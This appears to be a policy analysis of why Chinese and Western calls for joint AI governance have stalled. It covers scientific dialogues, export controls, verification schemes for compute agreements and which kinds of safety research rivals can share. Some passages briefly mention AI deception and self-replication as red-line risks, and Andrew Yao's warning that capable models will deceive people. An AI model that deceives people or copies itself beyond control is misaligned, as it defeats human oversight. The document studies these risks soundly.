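Evaluations may be an especially awkward area for cooperation. Bucknall and colleagues' *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers could reveal sensitive information to a partner. It finds research on verification and shared protocols more suitable. Chinese and American testers could therefore agree on how to run a biology test while each side kept its own questions secret.

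China had a larger part in the second edition, which followed a meeting on 18 and 19 May 2026. Five of the 14 steering committee members came from Chinese institutions, including Zhou Bowen of Shanghai AI Laboratory. Alibaba, ByteDance, Huawei and Ant Group had contributors, though none of the four appears in the 2025 list. CAICT also had contributors, but DeepSeek and Moonshot did not.

The new edition, by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), has one recommendation that comes close to a technical standard, which is that anyone reporting an evaluation should state the system's version, the test environment, the task, the success criteria and the methods used to draw out the system's abilities. If laboratories did this, a Chinese regulator could at least see why an American result differed from its own. A companion report sets out ten principles for managing AI agents, such as giving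 each agent a traceable identity and no more access than it needs.

### Two reports, two sponsors

The *International AI Safety Report* reviews the evidence on what advanced AI can do and how dangerous it is. Governments asked for it at Bletchley, and staff at the British AI Security Institute help run its secretariat. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that 29 countries, including China, each nominated someone to its advisory panel, as did the UN, the OECD and the EU. The United States backed the first edition but is not among the nominating countries listed in the second.

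China had a limited part in the report. The panel gave only technical feedback, and the writing team had the final say. Yao and Zhang were senior advisers, and a researcher from Concordia AI helped write the report. The report lists 18 industry reviewers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, but no Chinese developer (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). It makes no policy recommendations, so nominating a panel member does not mean that China accepted any particular rule. Bengio also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which has a similar task and a broader scope.

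A year before their report on frontier AI, Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh led a paper with a more political purpose. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being of Humanity* (Zeng, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, 2025) proposes common testing tools as part of a global system centred on the UN. The World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation that China launched, sponsored the paper. Contributors came from Alibaba Cloud, Tencent, MiniMax and CAICT, and from universities in Britain, Germany, Brazil and Russia, but no American frontier developer took part.

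Everyone in the paper's writing group worked for a Chinese institution or the conference. The paper repeats several Chinese government positions, including criticism of export controls. Its call for shared tests is therefore better evidence of what Chinese institutions will support than of what American ones would accept.

### Unofficial talks between the United States and China

Some talks involve only the United States and China. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have discussed AI and national security since 2019. In the early years, Fu Ying led the Chinese side and John Allen, a retired general, led the American side. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, discussed AI risks with Xi Jinping in 2023. In January 2024 the Financial Times reported that people from OpenAI and Anthropic had met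 Chinese experts twice in Geneva in 2023.

These meetings publish much less than IDAIS, so it is harder to say what their participants agreed on. Siddiqui and colleagues instead looked for common ground in 44 American and Chinese government and company documents. They found at least moderate overlap on every major risk they tracked except privacy. Overlap was among the strongest on unreliable systems and users' limited ability to see how a system works. But they collected the documents in April 2024, and Trump has since revoked one of the most important American ones, Biden's executive order on AI.

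### Did governments pick up these ideas?

The red lines resemble several later texts. Ten weeks after the Beijing meeting, ministers in Seoul named deception, self-replication and help with chemical and biological weapons as possible signs of severe risk. The similarity probably comes from shared sources, since testers had already checked in early 2023, a year before the Beijing statement, whether GPT-4 could replicate on its own. China did not endorse the Seoul text.

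The link to Chinese companies is a little stronger. Zhipu's chief executive signed the red lines, and the scientists then presented them to Chinese officials and business leaders, including 01.AI founder Kai-Fu Lee, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Zhipu and 01.AI were later two of the three Chinese companies that joined the Seoul commitments. The Beijing meeting may have helped persuade them, though neither company is known to have said so.

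The best evidence that language from the scientists' statements has spread comes from the China AI Safety and Development Association. Its February 2025 proposal used the terms "red lines" and, in the English version only, "early warning thresholds", which had also appeared in the Venice statement five months earlier. Fu Ying, who had signed that statement, spoke for the association at its launch. The association is not the government, so its use of these terms does not show that the government has adopted them.

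Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework of July 2025 also has red lines for self-replication and deception, and a warning level that comes before them. Two of the laboratory's researchers had signed the Venice statement, but the idea of a warning level is older. Zhou Bowen had suggested yellow and red lines at a Shanghai conference two months before the Venice meeting.

The only connection between the dialogues and the Chinese government's own texts is their similarity. Xi warned of loss of control in July 2026 but did not propose red lines. The government was also interested in human control before IDAIS began, as its UN ambassador called for a "stop button" in July 2023. Many IDAIS signatories backed a public appeal in September 2025 for governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, governments have not done so.

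In 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that only people should authorise a nuclear strike. An American government commission on AI had recommended in 2021 that the United States affirm this principle and seek the same promise from China and Russia, and the United States later did both. Experts in the Brookings talks had discussed human oversight of military AI for years, which may have made the idea familiar to Chinese officials. But no negotiator appears to have publicly credited those talks, so their influence on China's decision is plausible but unproven.

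### Can unofficial scientists make a difference?

Critics can fairly say that these scientists chose themselves. Nine of the 19 people who signed at Ditchley signed again in Shanghai, according to the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*. People who think the dangers are exaggerated have little reason to attend, so agreement among attendees is weak evidence of opinion in either country. Supporters may also be too close to the process. *International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) calls such meetings a promising way to reduce large-scale risks, and its co-author Fynn Heide runs the Safe AI Forum.

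Participants also cannot commit anyone else to what they sign, and sometimes that includes their own companies. Zhipu's chief executive signed the red lines, but by December 2025 the company still had not published the safety framework it had promised.

Defenders reply that arms control often began with unofficial talks between scientists. The Pugwash conferences have brought together scientists from rival countries since 1957. In September 1962, American and Soviet participants proposed using sealed, automatic earthquake detectors to check whether a country was secretly testing nuclear weapons underground. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev took up the idea in a letter to President John F. Kennedy that December. The two sides still couldn't agree on inspections, so their 1963 treaty didn't cover underground tests. Even so, the scientists' proposal had reached a head of government within three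 months, and historians can trace it through documents.

Those scientists had a specific device to offer, and the AI dialogues have not yet produced one. One might come from research that Dong, a security scholar at CISS, proposes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*. Dong wants Chinese, American and other researchers to work out how an independent inspector could check a model without seeing its weights or the company's trade secrets. Dong also warns that deciding where to put the red lines will remain political even with verification.

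## Why have the calls for joint governance not gone further?

Scientists from China and the West have agreed on red lines that their governments have not turned into rules. The five main explanations are rivalry between the United States and China, the exclusion of China from some technical work, different aims, the difficulty of checking compliance, and doubts about China's sincerity. Several can be true at once. Rivalry has the most direct evidence. The difficulty of checking compliance is a serious obstacle to a treaty but a much smaller one to a shared voluntary test.

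### Rivalry and export controls

Many American leaders see AI as a race and doubt that slowing down would make them safer. When an interviewer asked Vice President JD Vance in 2025 about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too and Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) quotes the exchange to show why any limit would need checks.

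The US government also restricts what China can buy. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule against Chinese companies renting American chips abroad. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that gives companies headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power, as National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains. The limit is roughly the power of 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. Chip shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because the department thinks buyers there are more likely to pass chips on. Brazil, Indonesia and Malaysia had signed the WAICO agreement in July.

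The rule could deprive Chinese developers of a lot of computing power. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026), the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent. In the same article, Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council said export controls upset Beijing more than practically anything else, except perhaps Taiwan.

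The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reported that China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures over the US rule curbing China's access to AI chips, and said the rule went against understandings between the two leaders. Chen Hong of East China Normal University called American policy "technological containment" in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*. The rule came just before the Shenzhen summit, and could easily have persuaded Chinese officials that the safety talks were a cover for keeping China behind.

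The United States has also restricted AI models, applying export controls to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 12 June 2026. According to Financial Express' *What is WAICO?*, Anthropic had to block foreign nationals, even those living in the United States, and suspended access more widely because it couldn't immediately verify users' nationality. The government lifted the controls on 30 June. The controls affected America's allies as much as China, so they weren't simply a way to contain China, but they showed foreign customers that Washington could cut off a frontier model at short notice.

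Still, export controls have not prevented every agreement. The United States had been restricting advanced chip sales to China for a year when China endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and the two countries agreed on the incident channel three months after the June controls. The November rule isn't a complete ban, since officials will review licence applications case by case, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also removed an earlier control on exporting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Rivalry is therefore a better explanation for why agreements between the two countries stay short and require little of either than for why they would have none.

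### Exclusion from joint testing

China took no part in the closed session on testing at Bletchley or in the joint exercises of the network of AI safety institutes. A government that had no say in a test method has less reason to adopt it. Some Western plans would also bring China in late. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies develop frontier AI together, and leaves "agreements with adversaries" to the last of five phases.

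Security is one reason to exclude rivals from joint testing. Bucknall and colleagues' *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* points out that joint tests can require each partner to give the other privileged access to its models and testing systems, and that a hostile partner could compromise both.

But exclusion alone can't explain very much. China had no national institute to send when the network formed, and the bodies it does belong to, such as the UN and SC 42, have not produced a test for dangerous capabilities either. Chinese scientists also did not need to be in the network to work with Americans. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, and it has remained the largest since. Chinese laboratories can also download and run Inspect, the British institute's testing software. By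 being outside the network, they mainly miss the chance to compare results and build trust.

### Different aims

Chinese texts usually put development, access and sovereignty first, while Western safety texts prioritize catastrophic risk. For example, Xi's measurable pledges in July 2026 were all about capacity-building, whereas the ministers in Seoul had promised proposals for risk thresholds.

The contrast between the two governments has become less clear. Financial Express reported that the statement from the July 2026 conference in Shanghai supported guardrails for frontier models and defined boundaries for AI agents. Meanwhile, the Trump administration has put growth ahead of safety rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) had already reported that lawmakers in both countries were backing off from stricter rules for fear of falling behind the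 other. If so, the bigger problem may be that both governments want to avoid falling behind.

Different aims can help negotiators, because each side has something to trade. The Non-Proliferation Treaty paired inspections with a promise of help with peaceful nuclear energy. Belfield suggests a similar deal for AI, in which only countries with safety rules certified by an international agency could import the most advanced chips. The offer would be worth less to China as its own chips improve. Investors seem to expect some improvement, since shares in the Chinese chipmaker SMIC rose as much as 9 percent the day after the November rule came out.

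### What would inspectors have to check?

Researchers at MIRI have drafted a treaty under which the United States and China could ban very large training runs. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ computing operations, a hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The researchers admit that the political will for such a treaty does not exist.

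Inspectors would have four jobs:

| Job | What they could use now | What is missing | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find hidden data centres | Satellite images, power records, informants | A way to find small or disguised sites | Little, if satellites do the work |
| Follow new chips from factory to data centre | Trade data and sales records | A shared registry of chips | Customers and supply chains |
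| Confirm that declared training happened as described | Site visits, billing records, power meters | Tamper-resistant meters in chips, and proofs of how a company trained a model | Model designs, data and site security |
| Rule out secret work on known chips | Interviews and whistleblowers | Devices that record a data centre's traffic without revealing it | Anything passing through the cables |

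Large data centres are fairly easy to find. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), one with computing power equal to 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks unusual on a building of its size. At 1,000 chips, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller sites. But *How to Catch a GPU* also concludes that nobody could rule out a deliberately hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Hidden sites matter more as algorithms improve, because a smaller site can then train an equally dangerous model.

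The tools for checking what happens inside a data centre are less mature. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms and finds that those a treaty would need most are the least ready. Inspectors could visit sites and read power meters today, but a meter can't distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. A chip that securely counted its own operations could take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to come into wide enough use.

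Secrecy makes all of this harder. An inspector who can read a company's training data to check its story can also steal it. Cankaya and colleagues propose a way round this:

1. A device on every cable into the data centre computes a fingerprint, or hash, of each piece of traffic. The fingerprint identifies the data but doesn't reveal it.
2. The inspector receives only the fingerprints, and the company can watch that line to make sure nothing else gets out.
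3. The company stores the original data.
4. Later the inspector picks fingerprints at random, and the company sends the matching data to a secure facility, which checks it without showing it to the inspector.

If the company had falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one false record. Nobody has built the device yet, although its designers think a small team of engineers could make a demonstration version in a few months. The device would depend on guards or cameras to make sure no cable bypassed it.

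Even perfect control of chips would not remove the risk, because better algorithms can make a permitted training run more dangerous. MIRI's draft would therefore ban some research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that few people can currently advance frontier AI, which should make them easier to monitor, but that AI is likely to automate much of their work.

To enforce a duty to test models before release, an inspector has to know that the developer ran the agreed test properly and released the same model it tested. The second is easy to check for open-weight models, because anyone can compare the released file's fingerprint with the one recorded at the test. Customers of a closed model see only its answers, so they can't make that comparison. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) describes a method for proving, in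 milliseconds instead of minutes, that a particular model produced an answer. Proving how a developer trained the model is much harder, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026).

Neither proof would show that the test was any good. To judge its quality, the inspector would need to see the questions and how hard the testers pushed the model, and questions about biological weapons are themselves sensitive. Baker and colleagues think that states could eventually check such rules in six largely independent ways, three using hardware and three relying on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. The methods that rely on people are closest to ready, but they work only if someone who knows about a violation reveals it, deliberately or not.

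### How long would a checked agreement last?

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one six months behind. The follower learns much of what it knows from the leader, so if the leader stopped and the follower secretly carried on, the follower would need 12 months to catch up. That gives the leader time to notice and respond. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, and after two years the follower could catch up in under six months. After about 19 months in Gan's example, detecting a breach quickly enough costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that period to about 32 months, and if the cost doubles, the pause never works.

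These numbers come from an invented scenario and are not forecasts. They are probably optimistic, because the model includes only the money spent on monitoring and not the danger of exposing secrets. Gan cites the political scientists Coe and Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because the openness that would reassure a rival can also help it attack.

In the model, a follower with as many chips as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. So American chip controls may make a pause easier to police but also make China less willing to agree to one.

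The difficulty of verification is a good explanation for why no treaty limits training, but not for why there are no weaker agreements, because the two governments have never published a proposed limit that inspectors could check. States can also agree without verification, as they did in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspectors. But the Soviet Union signed that convention and secretly ran a huge weapons programme.

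### Which safety work can rivals share?

Bucknall and colleagues asked whether each of four kinds of technical work could make AI more powerful everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets, or give a rival an opening for sabotage. They answered by reasoning through examples rather than running experiments.

| Kind of work | Main danger | Safer places to start |
|---|---|---|
| Research on verification | Learning about the other side's hardware, or planting a hidden flaw that lets it fake compliance | Open designs that outsiders can attack for a reward |
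| Shared protocols | Governments or companies writing rules that favour themselves | A common definition of an AI incident |
| Shared infrastructure | Using common computers to build dangerous systems | Testing software |
| Evaluations | Revealing weapons knowledge, or ways to draw out a model's full abilities | Tests for false or biased content |

They judge the first two kinds of work less challenging than the others. Rival states have both gained from this kind of exchange before. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In 1988 American and Soviet teams measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites, and two years later a 1974 treaty limiting the size of such tests took effect.

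By design, the study does not assess how useful each kind of work would be, so the safest topics may not be the most valuable. Defining an AI incident seems both safe and valuable, because the planned US-China channel needs a definition and writing one would not require either country to reveal anything about its models.

Checks on chip exports could also serve as practice for a wider agreement. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests live video tours, in which an auditor tells data centre staff where to point the camera. The technology is simple, but China is unlikely to help improve methods that would first be used to enforce restrictions against it.

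*Moving beyond competition*, a Cambridge study by Turobov, Coyle and Harding, looks for common ground outside frontier safety. They collected 714 documents on AI that the UN, NATO, the World Trade Organization and the OECD published between 2016 and March 2024. They used ChatGPT to help identify themes, reviewed the results by hand and mapped the connections between them. They found that the four organisations' approaches complement each other more than they conflict, and they recommend starting cooperation in agriculture, education, cybersecurity, the environment and healthcare.

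This is only weak evidence about what China would accept. The collection contains no Chinese government texts, and 71 percent of it comes from the OECD and NATO, neither of which includes China. Four of the five fields are attractive partly because they avoid the hardest security questions. A joint project on crop disease might build trust, but researchers wouldn't learn from it how to test whether a model would help with biological weapons. Cybersecurity, the fifth field, is more relevant but much more sensitive.

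### Does China mean it?

MIRI says China has consistently signalled since at least 2017 that it is willing to engage on AI governance. Its July 2026 memo quotes Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang, who told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries could become a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. Ding said China was ready to discuss robust rules under the UN. The memo also quotes leading figures in China's AI safety association, such as Andrew Yao, who warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people.

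Sceptics see China's calls for joint governance as a bid for influence. Analysts interviewed by Reuters thought China wanted to become a rule-maker and to offer developing countries an alternative to American chips, cloud services and models, according to Financial Express. Critics of WAICO make a similar argument.

Actions that require China to give something up are better evidence than speeches, which we would expect under either reading. Some of the statements MIRI collected also come from scientists who don't set policy. The evidence from China's actions is mixed. China requires its companies to get approval before they offer chatbots to the public, and it is drafting a mandatory standard on agent safety. But it has not made tests for dangerous capabilities compulsory or offered to let foreigners inspect a data centre.

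China could want influence and also worry about losing control of AI. The United States promoted peaceful nuclear technology in the 1950s partly to win friends in the Cold War, and the agency that came out of that effort still carries out useful inspections. Chinese officials also have reason to question Washington's motives, since it proposed an exchange of testing methods in the same month that it tightened the chip rules.

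### What would tell the explanations apart?

| Explanation | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rivalry | Safety talks stall when Washington tightens chip rules and resume when it loosens them | Experts exchange testing methods while the November rule is in force |
| Exclusion | China accepts an invitation to a joint test and then adopts the method at home | China declines, or takes part and changes nothing |
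| Different aims | China accepts a testing duty in return for chips or technology | China refuses the same duty even with a generous offer |
| Verification | The two governments agree on a limit but break off over inspections | They never get as far as discussing a limit |
| Insincerity | China asks for global rules but leaves its own developers free of them | China makes biological weapons tests compulsory for its own models, including open ones |

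The simplest experiment would be to invite China's AI safety association to a joint exercise on a topic that involves few secrets, such as how well models refuse harmful requests in Mandarin. The network has already run a test of this kind, so the method exists. If the association declined, it would be hard to blame exclusion or the difficulty of inspections.

Early 2027 should also provide some evidence of how much rivalry limits cooperation. The US-China trade truce expires in January, and foreign data centres that already serve Chinese AI companies have 90 days to get licences under the November rule. If specialists from the two countries meet to compare tests during those months, chip controls are a smaller obstacle than they look. If they don't meet, the reason will be harder to identify unless one of the governments explains it.
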